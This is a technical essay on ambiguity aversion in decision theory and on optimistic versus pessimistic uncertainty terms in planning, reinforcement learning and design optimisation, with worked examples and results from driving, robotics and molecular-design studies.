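- *Sticking to the plan.* If the yellow prize costs $30, the best plan is to buy it and then bet on black. If it costs $40, the best plan is not to buy it and to bet on red. On hearing that the ball is not yellow, the person faces the same choice with the same evidence in both cases, yet bets according to a cost already paid.
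- *Discarding models.* To make black acceptable after the $30 purchase, the person could discard every urn with fewer than 15 black balls. Nothing in the evidence rules those urns out.
- *Restricting the set of models.* The conflict disappears if the set contains every recombination of one model's chance of yellow with another model's odds between red and black. For this urn, one recombination gives red a probability of 1/9, which contradicts the 30 known red balls.

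Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these are trade-offs, not signs of irrationality. A theory can have any two of three things: unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that people later want to carry out. Someone who declines to hear about the yellow ball is giving up information to gain commitment. If they could commit to a plan, hearing more would never leave them worse off, because they could plan to ignore it.

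Siniscalchi changes the example so that the information has a use. The information then raises the value of the best plan from $33 to $67 if the person can commit, but adds no value if they can't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes, because the urge to smoke is outside the smoker's control, but they argue that a person can simply revise a decision model that leads to such conflicts. Siniscalchi argues that someone who has reflected on these preferences and kept them has no more reason to be embarrassed than the smoker. *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* adds that many of the objections do not apply to several newer models of ambiguity, and that Ellsberg's urns are a poor way to see why sensible people might be ambiguity averse.

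The objections matter less for a program that computes a policy once and then follows it without planning again. Its actions may still depend on events that can no longer happen, as in the $30 purchase. Pessimistic value iteration avoids this too. It penalises each step separately, so the action it planned for a state still has the highest score when it reaches that state. Penalising each step separately also makes the total penalty larger, because the imaginary opponent can in effect choose a new worst case every time.

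### Choosing the set of models

Unlike Ellsberg's urn, a reward model for essays comes with no description that determines which models are possible. If C includes every conceivable model, all essays have the same terrible worst case, so someone has to restrict C or choose λ. In the example above, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 changed the choice from B to A.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that a single prior can be just as arbitrary. They imagine someone asking you whether all cydophines are abordites, when you don't know which subject these invented words belong to. A Bayesian must assign this a probability, and Savage's axioms allow any number. The axioms also permit someone to be certain, against all the evidence, that smoking is harmless. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler conclude that rational beliefs need justification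 as well as coherence.

Their practical example is an official deciding whether to give newborns a vaccine that prevents some deaths and causes others, at unknown rates. They think it would be irrational for the official to make up a probability and act on it. The official could instead follow the default practice or plan for the worst case. They admit that neither is perfectly rational, because defaults favour the status quo and the worst-case rule violates the sure-thing principle. This argument supports allowing ambiguity aversion when there is very little evidence, but not requiring it, and it is weaker where past cases can supply a prior.

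### Preference or correction

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people make Ellsberg's choices because caution usually serves them well. Someone who offers you a bet or a used car often knows more than you do and may have set the odds against you. Caution is sensible in such cases, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider it a mistake with an urn that nobody can manipulate.

A learned objective falls between these cases, because nobody is cheating but the optimiser's curse still inflates the estimate for the chosen option. A penalty on uncertainty can therefore be justified as a correction for this bias, without any aversion to ignorance. If the prior is right, Bayesian shrinkage already makes the same correction, so any further penalty needs another justification. Ellsberg imagines a critic objecting on these grounds that the cautious person is "double-counting" bad possibilities already included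 in the estimate. The cautious person replies that the best estimate rests on very little information, and that when the stakes are high it is reasonable to ask how much one might lose.

With a prior mean of 5 and a prior standard deviation of 1, shrinkage corrected the values of options A, B and C to 5.00, 5.25 and 5.04, so a chooser who is neutral about uncertainty picks B. The remaining standard deviations are 0.20, 0.71 and 0.89. Subtracting them gives 4.80, 4.54 and 4.15, which puts A first. Because shrinkage had already corrected the estimates, this subtraction expresses a preference for less uncertainty, and choosing A over B lowers the value obtained by 0.25 on average.

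Giving up B's higher average payoff is easier to accept when the same errors affect every choice. Over 1,000 choices like this one with independent errors, always taking B instead of A gains 250 on average with a standard deviation of 23, so B is almost certain to do better. If the same errors recur in all 1,000 choices, B has a 37% chance of doing worse. But someone who dislikes large losses would be cautious in that case even if the odds were known. A person with an exponential utility function would also use the formula f − u²/(2λ) to value a normally distributed payoff with known odds. The penalty in a program could therefore reflect aversion to ignorance or aversion to risk.

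Decision theory therefore allows either a negative or a positive β as a preference, but requires neither. Ellsberg found a minority who preferred the unknown odds, and noted that a rule based on the most favourable reasonable estimate would describe them. The case for exploration doesn't depend on preferring unknown odds, since a neutral agent can also have reason to explore.

If the penalty is a preference, someone has to decide whose it should be. In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) consider an engineer who trains medical software for hospitals that may differ from those in the training data. They treat the choice between average and worst-case performance as a value judgement for the doctor who uses the software. Their method trains a model for a range of trade-offs between the two, so the doctor can choose one later. Correcting inflated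 estimates, however, is a job for the engineer, who knows how many options the search compared and how much data each estimate had.

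## What happens when the same system is run with each sign

Published algorithms usually differ in their networks, data and tuning as well as in their uncertainty terms, so benchmark tables are weak evidence about how much the sign of β matters. A better test is to keep one system and change only how its uncertainty enters the objective.

Filos's thesis, *Planning with learned ignorance-aware models*, calls such objectives *knowledge equivalents*. A planner may have many plausible predictions of how well a plan would turn out, and a knowledge equivalent reduces them to one score that accounts for ignorance. (Economists use the similar term "certainty equivalent" for the guaranteed sum someone would accept in place of a gamble.) The thesis applies the idea to learning from expert demonstrations, from imperfect demonstrations and from rewards. The papers behind its work on expert demonstrations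 and on rewards each compare several ways to calculate the score.

### Driving on unfamiliar roads

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, propose a method for self-driving cars called *robust imitative planning*:

1. Train several neural networks on recordings of expert driving. Each network estimates the likelihood that an expert would follow a given path in a given scene.
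2. Score a candidate path by the logarithm of its likelihood under each network, and combine the scores by taking their minimum, mean or maximum.
3. Add a term that rewards paths ending near the goal.
4. Adjust the path to raise the total, take the first action, and plan again.

The minimum is a pessimistic rule, the mean a neutral one and the maximum an optimistic one. They can choose three different paths from the same scores:

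| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −2 | −12 | −12 | −5 | **−1** |
| B | −2 | −2 | −5 | −5 | **−3** | −2 |
| C | −4 | −4 | −4 | **−4** | −4 | −4 |

If path A crosses a kerb and only the third network's score reflects this, the maximum ignores the warning.

Taking the minimum is more pessimistic when the ensemble is larger. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, so taking the minimum resembles setting β = −0.85. With ten networks, it resembles setting β = −1.54.

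The mean is also more cautious than it looks, because it averages logarithms. A likelihood near zero has a very large negative logarithm, so a single network's estimate can almost rule out a path. Averaging the likelihoods themselves gives about 0.17 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.02 for C, so that rule would choose A, as the maximum does.

To test the three rules, Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL in a driving simulator. The networks learned from the simulator's autopilot in one town that had no hills, roundabouts or turns at unusual angles. The cars then drove 27 unfamiliar routes, ten times each. A trial counted as a success if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation. The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard errors, and includes a planner that uses a single network:

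| Task | Routes | Single network | Maximum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 7 | 74 ± 11 | 69 ± 9 | 84 ± 14 | 87 ± 14 |
| Busy town | 11 | 47 ± 15 | 51 ± 21 | 65 ± 23 | 63 ± 5 |
| Hills | 4 | 70 ± 11 | 75 ± 0 | 98 ± 8 | 88 ± 13 |
| Roundabouts | 5 | 20 ± 9 | 6 ± 10 | 38 ± 6 | 42 ± 6 |

These percentages correspond to 137 successes in 270 trials for the maximum, 188 for the mean and 186 for the minimum. Optimism therefore reduced the number of successes, while pessimism and neutrality did about equally well overall. The single network had about 142 successes, so the ensemble brought no benefit when the planner used its most favourable estimate.

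On hills, the mean succeeded in 39 of 40 trials and the minimum in 35. If the two rules were equally good and the trials independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The lead may also be real. Filos and colleagues warn that an ensemble can contain a pessimistic but uninformative model, and the minimum would then depend on that model alone. They suggest softer rules that use the worst few models instead of the single worst.

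Infraction rates per kilometre give pessimism slightly more support. The minimum had the lowest rate of the three rules on every task except hills, where its rate was about seven times that of the mean. However, the standard errors are often nearly as large as the rates.

A test on recorded journeys in Boston and Singapore, in which the planner had to predict the path a human driver took, gave a more consistent ranking. In Boston, the average error was 3.64 metres for a single network, 3.53 for the maximum, 3.39 for the mean and 3.29 for the minimum, with standard errors of 0.05 or less. The minimum was also the most accurate in Singapore. But these were predictions in fairly ordinary traffic, so they are weak evidence of how a car would cope on an unfamiliar road.

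### Asking an expert when uncertainty is high

Every rule failed more than half of the roundabout trials. Scoring paths more cautiously can't help much if every available path is poor or no network scores a good one highly. Filos and colleagues therefore added a variant, AdaRIP, which hands control to an expert when the networks' scores for the chosen path vary too much. The program records the expert's actions and updates the networks on them. In the tests, the simulator's autopilot served as the expert, and success rates on the hardest tasks rose with more demonstrations.

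AdaRIP uses ignorance to decide where to gather data, as an optimistic learner does, but the car does not have to try the uncertain path itself, provided an expert can take over in time. Filos and colleagues examined 50 crashes and found that the networks' disagreement four seconds beforehand was a useful warning, but a single network's likelihood was not. They also note that the updates can make the networks forget what they learned earlier and may need many demonstrations.

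### An ensemble from one model and one value function

Training many networks takes a lot of computation. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2022) instead obtains an ensemble from one model of the environment and one value function, which many programs already have. The value function estimates a state's value directly. The program can also simulate one step with the model and add the predicted reward to the discounted value of the state it reaches. It can repeat this for two steps, three steps and so on, and each length gives another estimate of the same value.

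Suppose the value function values a state at 10, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. The model predicts a reward of 1 and a next state worth 9, so the one-step estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. If the step after that also gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 4, the two-step estimate is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 4 = 5.1. The three estimates have a mean of 8.1 and a standard deviation of 2.1, so the state scores 6.0 at β = −1, 8.1 at β = 0 and 10.2 at β = +1.

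A perfect model and a perfect value function would produce the same estimate at every rollout length, so disagreement means at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because both can contain the same error. In five video games, disagreement was low on levels the program had trained on and higher on new ones, and training on more levels reduced it.

Filos and colleagues tested both signs in a gridworld of 25 squares. The training data came from random movement and left out one corner. A program that sought disagreement reached the missing corner more often than programs that moved at random or ignored uncertainty. To test the opposite sign, they raised the chance that a random move replaced the chosen one from 10% to 50%. A program that avoided disagreement still tended to stay out of the corner. The gridworld had no rewards, so the tests show that the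 sign steers behaviour as intended, but not that either sign earns more reward.

### Separating the bonus from the averaging

An experiment with a simulated walking robot did measure rewards. The robot normally earns between 0 and 1 at each step, depending on its posture and speed. Filos and colleagues made exploration harder by replacing every reward below a threshold with zero, so that a clumsy first attempt earned nothing. They started from Dreamer, a program that learns a policy from simulated experience, and added two variants. One plans its actions using the average of the value estimates, and the other adds the standard deviation as a bonus. The highest possible score is 1,000:

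| Threshold | Dreamer | Average only | Average plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 720 | 860 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 570 | 690 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 210 | 330 |

At a threshold of 0.3, planning with the average raised the score by 120 and the bonus raised it by another 310. At 0.5, the gains were 130 and 120. Each figure comes from only three runs. The bonus's gain is more than four standard errors from zero at 0.3 but only about 1.3 at 0.5, so the evidence that the bonus helps is weaker for the hardest task. With no threshold, every version had the maximum score, so the bonus made no difference.

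The first gain does not come from averaging alone, because both variants also plan ahead as they act, while Dreamer only follows its learned policy. Filos and colleagues isolated averaging better in MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, where they changed only the targets from which the value function learned. In Breakout, averaged targets scored 22.0, compared with 13.8 for one-step targets and 4.2 for five-step targets. In Space Invaders, the scores were 97.3, 53.9 and 28.6. In Freeway, averaging barely improved on one-step targets. None of these programs had an uncertainty term, so researchers who compare an ordinary program with an optimistic ensemble may credit the bonus with gains that come from averaging.

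### One variance estimate for exploring and for staying safe

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, use a single algorithm with both signs. They start from a posterior over environments and estimate how much a policy's value varies across it. Under a fixed policy, this variance satisfies an *uncertainty Bellman equation*,

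U(s) = γ² [u(s) + average of U over the next states],

where γ is the discount factor and u(s) is the uncertainty that one step contributes. Uncertainty therefore passes back from later states to earlier ones, much as value does. A state can have a high U because it leads somewhere unfamiliar, even if the next step is predictable.

Earlier equations of this kind gave an upper limit on the variance. In a small example with four possible environments, the earlier method gives 21.3, while the true variance is 15.7. Luis and colleagues prove that their equation is exact if learning about one action reveals nothing about another and no state recurs within an episode. For neural networks they use a simpler approximation, which also tends to overestimate the variance.

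The algorithm, QU-SAC, chooses a policy that maximises

(average estimated value) + λ√U,

so λ plays the part of β. It is positive for exploration and negative for learning from a fixed dataset.

The exploration experiments without neural networks used a square grid called DeepSea. Each move takes the program down one row and either left, with no penalty, or right, with a small penalty. The only reward is in the bottom right corner. On a 20-by-20 grid, random moves would reach it less than once in 500,000 attempts. A bonus based on the new equation led to lower regret than the other methods tested, including a form of Thompson sampling. It also had the lowest regret in a building of seven rooms, where states recur and the proof does not apply.

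QU-SAC performed best on four of six robot-control tasks with rare rewards. One of the methods it was compared with was a neutral version, which used the same kind of ensemble with no bonus. The neutral version did not explore enough to find the reward on a task that requires swinging a pendulum upright.

With λ negative, QU-SAC averaged 70.2 on twelve D4RL datasets. Luis and colleagues' own implementation of MOPO averaged 66.8, and the best method in their table averaged 79.3. QU-SAC also took the lower of two value estimates as an extra safeguard, as many offline methods do. When they removed it and relied on the uncertainty penalty alone, the average was 70.4, which rules out the extra safeguard as the source of the performance.

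These experiments use a bonus online and a penalty offline, the setting that suits each sign. They support those choices, but they do not measure how much the wrong sign hurts performance.

### Optimistic actions and cautious learning

That cost can depend on where in a program the optimism enters. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) describes a robot controller that uses one ensemble in two ways. When the robot acts, a plan gets the highest score that any model in the ensemble assigns to it. When the value function learns, it gets the median score. Changing one part at a time gave these results on a simulated two-legged robot:

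| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Optimistic when acting, median when learning | 5,546 ± 201 |
| Cautious when acting as well | 5,238 ± 206 |
| Optimistic when learning as well | 3,567 ± 489 |
| One model instead of an ensemble | 1,998 ± 475 |

Removing optimism from the robot's actions slowed learning but hardly changed the final score. Adding optimism to the learning targets cut the score by more than a third. When the robot takes an overrated action, the real result can correct the estimate. An overrated target trains the value function to repeat the error, and later targets build on it.

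The robot learned online throughout, so the usual advice to be optimistic online and pessimistic offline is too coarse for a program like this. Removing the ensemble altogether caused the largest loss, but this also removed the median's protection against one bad model.

### Penalties of different sizes

*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) comes close to isolating the effect of a penalty by comparing two rules that use the same posterior in an offline experiment. The neutral rule chooses the action with the highest mean, and the pessimistic rule subtracts 0.75 standard deviations from each mean before choosing. The data contain little about one of the actions, which is a poor choice. With the smallest dataset, the neutral rule chose that action 49% of the time and the pessimistic rule 23%. With the largest, the figures were 2% and 0.1%, and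 the pessimistic rule's advantage in average value had shrunk from 0.053 to 0.004. The test may understate the effect of pessimism, because training had already made the shared posterior somewhat conservative.

The neutral rule did better on average in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, but the penalty there was much larger. With ten features and 95% confidence, the penalty formula subtracts about 5.2 standard deviations, seven times as much as in the Gaussian process experiment. A single comparison with a neutral rule therefore tests a particular size of penalty as well as its sign.

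Language-model researchers have also begun to try both signs. *SELAUR* (2026) trained agents for tasks such as online shopping, and reports that penalising uncertainty limited their ability to adapt. That result concerns an agent's uncertainty about its own actions, not ignorance about a learned objective. Exploring programs use a measure of prediction error as a bonus. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtract that measure from a reward model's scores when choosing among a language model's answers.

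## Whether ignorance can be measured where the optimiser goes

A penalty or bonus for uncertainty improves a choice only if u(x) is large where the model is wrong. In the driving tests of Filos and colleagues, disagreement between networks gave a useful warning four seconds before a crash. But a planner that penalises disagreement favours paths on which the networks agree, and the networks may all wrongly score some of these paths as safe.

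### Five ways to estimate ignorance

A Gaussian process has an explicit formula for its posterior variance:

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ kₓ.

Here k(x, x) is the prior variance at x, kₓ lists the covariances between x and the measured points, K holds the covariances among those points, and s² is the noise variance. The formula does not include the measured values, so surprising results leave σ unchanged unless someone re-estimates the kernel. The kernel's length scale determines how quickly σ rises with distance from a measurement. With a squared exponential kernel, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, σ at a distance of 1 from a single measurement is 0.82 if the length scale is 1 and 0.43 if it is 3.

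The networks in a *deep ensemble* start training from different random weights. If each network predicts a mean and a variance, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that the total variance is the sum of an aleatoric part, which is the average of the variances, and an epistemic part, which is the variance of the means. If five networks predict 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, each with a variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1 and the epistemic part is 0.4, so u(x), the square root of the epistemic part, is about 0.63. The survey calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, although their lead over other methods narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

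*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training, and this method leaves it on at prediction time. *Graph-Based Bayesian Optimization for Quantum Circuit Architecture Search with Uncertainty Calibrated Surrogates* (2025), for example, runs each input through the network 30 times and uses the standard deviation of the outputs as u(x). Suppose the last layer adds up ten units that contribute 0.5 each, and dropout switches off 30% of them and rescales the rest. The standard deviation is then about 1.0, whether the network learned those weights from a hundred examples or a million.

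*Last-layer confidence widths* are computed by treating a network's final layer as a linear model. The formula is √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), from Jin and colleagues, where the features φ are the activations that feed the layer. In the earlier example with 99 data points, the width was 0.1 for familiar features and 1 for a direction the data did not cover. But a network learns its features from the same data and may drop a distinction that never mattered in training. A new kind of case can then have the same features as a familiar one and get a width of 0.1.

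The fifth method, *random network distillation*, uses a network g with fixed random weights and trains a second network ĝ to copy its outputs on the training inputs. The measure of ignorance is the copying error,

u(x) = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖².

Suppose g computes x², and the copy is a straight line fitted at x = 0 and x = 1. The squared copying error is 0.06 at x = 0.5 and 36 at x = 3. Randomness in outcomes cannot inflate this error, because g is fixed. But the method uses no outcomes, so it measures how unfamiliar x is, not whether the learned objective is wrong there.

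### Networks that agree and are wrong

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on models that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement doesn't compare an input with the training inputs. It detects an unfamiliar input only if the networks' predictions for it differ, and networks with the same data and architecture often make similar predictions.

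*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. Nine of them had average errors between 2.45% and 2.50%. If the errors are normally distributed, the truth should fall within two standard deviations of the ensemble's prediction about 95% of the time. At one point on the beam in one test crash, it did so only 5% of the time, because the networks agreed closely and shared a bias.

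Architecture can cause this directly. Networks built from the common ReLU unit extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) tested an ensemble of such networks on predicting the curve 1/r² at distances r outside the training range. The networks extrapolated in the same direction, and their disagreement was only 0.09 times their error. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an ensemble's variance stays above zero outside the data, but this is reassuring only if the variance also grows with the error.

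Some shared errors come from networks that are too small. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle-physics paper, reports that every member of an ensemble of small networks overestimated the target. Averaging their predictions did not help, but larger networks trained for longer had almost no bias.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the algebra. Suppose network j's error is c(x) + eⱼ(x), where all the networks share c and the eⱼ are independent. For J networks,

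variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(e)/J,

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(e).

The shared error c has dropped out of the second line. With four networks whose errors each have a variance of 1, the results are:

| Errors | Var(c) | Var(e) | Variance of the average's error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Mostly shared | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

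The second ensemble disagrees a quarter as much as the first but has more than three times the error variance. Afrin and Shihab also prove that c cannot be determined from the scores alone, because the scores would be the same if every true value were higher by some amount h(x) and every network's error were lower by h(x).

More networks help only up to a point. If the correlation between errors is ρ, J networks are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. Afrin and Shihab audited four language-model judges and found that they were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones.

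### Why the optimiser finds the shared errors

Suppose a laboratory scores 10,000 candidate designs with an ensemble of networks. The best design is worth 3, and every network scores it correctly. The ensemble gives 110 worthless designs an average score of 5 each. The standard deviation across the networks is 5 for each of 100 of these designs and 0.1 for each of the other ten.

Disagreement flags 91% of the overrated designs, which would be a good result in a test on randomly chosen errors. But with β = −1, the 100 flagged designs score 0, the best design scores 3, and the ten overrated designs that were not flagged score 4.9. The optimiser picks one of those ten, and the laboratory gets nothing. A weaker search over 100 random designs would have included at least one of the ten only about 10% of the time.

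Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, use the term *feedback covariate shift* for a change in the data that comes from using a model to choose new inputs. In an ordinary shift, a model trained on summer photographs may do badly in winter, but the winter scenes were not chosen using the model. A protein engineer, however, fits a model to measured proteins and uses it to propose new ones. If the measurement noise had been different, the model would have been wrong in other places and the engineer would have proposed other proteins. Past error rates therefore have no simple relationship with errors on the proposals. Fannjiang and colleagues add that neither ensembles nor uncertainty estimates that networks learn directly come with formal guarantees, and that it is unclear how to obtain practically meaningful ones for Gaussian process variance.

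Their remedy extends *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's errors on known cases into a set of plausible values for a new one. For a proposed protein it works as follows:

1. Pick a possible value y and add the protein to the data as if its measured value were y.
2. For each point in the enlarged dataset, train the model on the other points and record the error on that point.
3. Weight each point by how likely the design algorithm would be to propose it, divided by how likely the original sampling was to produce it.
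4. Keep y in the set unless the proposed protein's error is among the largest, counting by weight. Repeat for other values of y.

If the weights are right, a 90% set contains the true value at least 90% of the time, whatever model is used, but the sets can become very wide. With 99 measured proteins that each have a weight of 1, a proposed protein with a weight above 11 has more than 10% of the total, and its set includes every possible value. Heavy optimisation then produces a valid but uninformative set. The 90% is also an average over repeated experiments and is not guaranteed for each protein. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using the method to choose how hard to optimise, by comparing the predicted gains with the width of the sets.

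### Measurements on plans and designs

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) compared disagreement among three networks with physical error in a simulated task where an arm pushes a T-shaped block. The networks predicted features of the next camera image, and a separate program converted those features into a block position, so errors were measured in pixels. One step ahead, disagreement ranked the errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56. Over an imagined plan, which is what a planner scores, the correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step.

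They then changed the physics partway through 200 trials and compared each with an identical trial without the change. "Surprise" is the difference between the model's prediction and the image features that arrived:

| Change | Physical error | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | ×2.79 | ×2.08 | ×0.77 |
| Higher friction | ×1.45 | ×1.30 | ×1.07 |
| Block shoved 80 pixels | ×11.2 | ×5.08 | ×1.00 |

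A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any change in the table. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of trials on the slippery floor, below its false-alarm rate of 5%.

The networks had not learned to use the block's motion. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the recent images with copies of the current one, which removes all visible motion, the one-step prediction error changed by less than 3%. If networks ignore motion, their predictions cannot differ over how a slippery floor affects it, so Khan and Šiljak do not expect a more varied ensemble to help. Their ensemble was trained for only about 5% as many steps as the publicly released model, but that model ignored motion too. They tested only one task and do not claim that MOReL or MOPO fail, since those methods use direct measurements of a robot's state instead of images.

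Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a related problem in the kind of model that Dreamer uses. They trained models on four simulated control tasks and started imagined episodes from unfamiliar states. The imagined states drifted back to familiar regions, while the real system would have gone elsewhere. In those regions the predictions of a five-network ensemble agreed, so disagreement shrank although the error remained. Predicted returns were too high when the familiar regions also had high rewards. In a model that used a robot's physical state directly, error and disagreement grew together, as a penalty based on disagreement requires. Berger and colleagues call their analysis of the drift qualitative, and Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift in their models.

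These studies show u(x) failing inside imagined plans, but they did not vary how hard the optimiser searched. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on the same learned models and measured how far predicted returns exceeded actual returns. Across the planners, the excess was 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans and 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. The paper found no evidence that adding a gradient-based optimiser exploited the model more than random sampling did. Most of the excess was expected, because the value estimates were optimistic by design.

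Results from chemistry are more encouraging. *Constrained Flow Optimization via Sequential Fine Tuning for Molecular Design* (2026) checked every molecule sampled during an optimisation run against a physics-based calculation, and the learned model's energy predictions were nearly identical to the calculated values. Optimising a learned model can therefore work if the search stays where the model is accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning-Guided Diffusion Models for 3D De Novo Molecular Design* (2025) reports low calibration errors, of 0.02 to 0.10, and uses them to justify guiding a search with uncertainty. But it measured those errors on molecules from its datasets, so they don't show that the uncertainty estimates are calibrated on the molecules a search would select.

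Keeping an optimiser close to the data can make its errors harder to detect. *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (2026) asked a model for designs with unachievable properties and tested four measures of uncertainty, including ensemble variance. The impossible targets were hardest to detect just outside the data and became steadily easier to detect with distance. An optimiser with a distance penalty operates in the harder region, although its errors there may also be smaller.

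New measurements can improve the uncertainty estimates. *Active learning-enabled multi-objective design of thermally conductive and mechanically compliant polymers* (2026) searched for flexible polymers that conduct heat, and added each selected polymer's results to the training data. The gap between predicted and actual errors, on a scale where 0 is perfect, fell from 3.29 to 0.24 for stiffness and from 1.05 to 0.63 for heat conduction. The starting values also show how poor u(x) can be before any feedback arrives, and an offline learner never gets that feedback.

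### Training a network to report its own ignorance

Another approach is to train a network to output its uncertainty directly. For a coin, the network would output a distribution Q over θ, the probability of heads. Q should be wide when the coin is unfamiliar and narrow once there is plenty of data. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves that the usual ways of training such a network do not produce faithful estimates of its uncertainty.

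The simplest way scores Q by the average loss of a θ drawn from it. With squared error, and y = 1 for heads and 0 for tails, this is

E(θ − y)² = (mean of Q − y)² + variance of Q.

The last term penalises any spread. If a coin lands heads 6 times in 10, a Q concentrated on 0.6 has an average loss of 0.24. A Q with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.15 has a loss of 0.2625. The network therefore minimises its loss by outputting complete certainty, whether after ten flips or ten million. Bengs and colleagues prove this for all convex losses, including the usual logarithmic loss.

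A common repair adds a penalty, with weight λ, when Q departs from a flat distribution. Bengs and colleagues prove that if λ is too small the network still reports certainty at once, and if it is too large some uncertainty remains even with unlimited data. They simulated a fair coin and measured the entropy of the best Q, where 0 means complete certainty and 9.97 means a flat distribution:

| λ | 10 flips | 1,000 flips | 100,000 flips |
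|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

For the larger values of λ the uncertainty does fall with more data, but λ sets its level. A network with λ = 10 and 100,000 flips has the same uncertainty as one with λ = 0.1 and 1,000 flips. Raising λ a hundredfold has the same effect on the uncertainty as throwing away 99% of the data, and the data don't indicate which λ is right.

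The theorems cover the losses proposed by 2022 and don't rule out a better one. They also don't apply to ensembles or Gaussian processes. Bengs and colleagues still consider the difficulty general, because ignorance is a property of the learner and there is no true value of it to train on. They think learning to estimate it has to be Bayesian and needs a prior.

### Sets of probabilities

In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that even a Bayesian posterior is the wrong tool. The chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1/52 from a standard pack, but an unknown pack may have missing or duplicate cards. A single distribution must divide its probability among specific outcomes even when the evidence supports only a group of them. Manchingal and colleagues propose that models output a range of probabilities,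 or a *credal set* of distributions, that narrows as evidence arrives.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, they report that four methods of this kind distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images better than Bayesian and ensemble methods did, and were better calibrated for their accuracy. They also report lower confidence in wrong answers on ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because they fool classifiers. The ImageNet-A test is closer to what an optimiser does, but nobody selected its images by searching for ones where the method's own uncertainty was low.

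Bayesians can reply that a distribution over probabilities already separates ignorance from knowledge. As Bengs and colleagues explain, a flat distribution over a coin's bias can only represent ignorance, whereas knowing that the coin is fair puts all the weight on a bias of one half. Both give heads a probability of one half, but they are different states of belief. Manchingal and colleagues concede that hierarchical Bayesian models can represent ignorance, but object to how much computation they need. They also object that priors are arbitrary, but that objection applies to the choice of a set as well.

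Sets also inherit the errors that ensemble members share. One of the four methods takes the highest and lowest probabilities that the members of an ensemble assign to each label. If five networks all give a wrong label a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, the range is narrow even though the label is wrong. Using the range instead of the average makes the choice more cautious where the networks disagree, but an optimiser can still exploit the errors they share.

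### Whether ignorance and randomness can be separated

The five estimators are meant to exclude randomness, but some researchers doubt that any method can do this exactly. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites experiments in which estimators of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty did about equally well at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting disagreement among human labellers. By contrast, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that its epistemic measure tracked the model's errors, while its aleatoric measure was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty can therefore be useful in a particular system, but a user can't assume from an estimator's name that it separates them.

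The boundary between randomness and ignorance also depends on the model. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of two classes that overlap on one feature, so that their labels look random. Adding a second feature separates the classes and removes most of the randomness, but the same data cover the larger feature space more sparsely, so ignorance increases.

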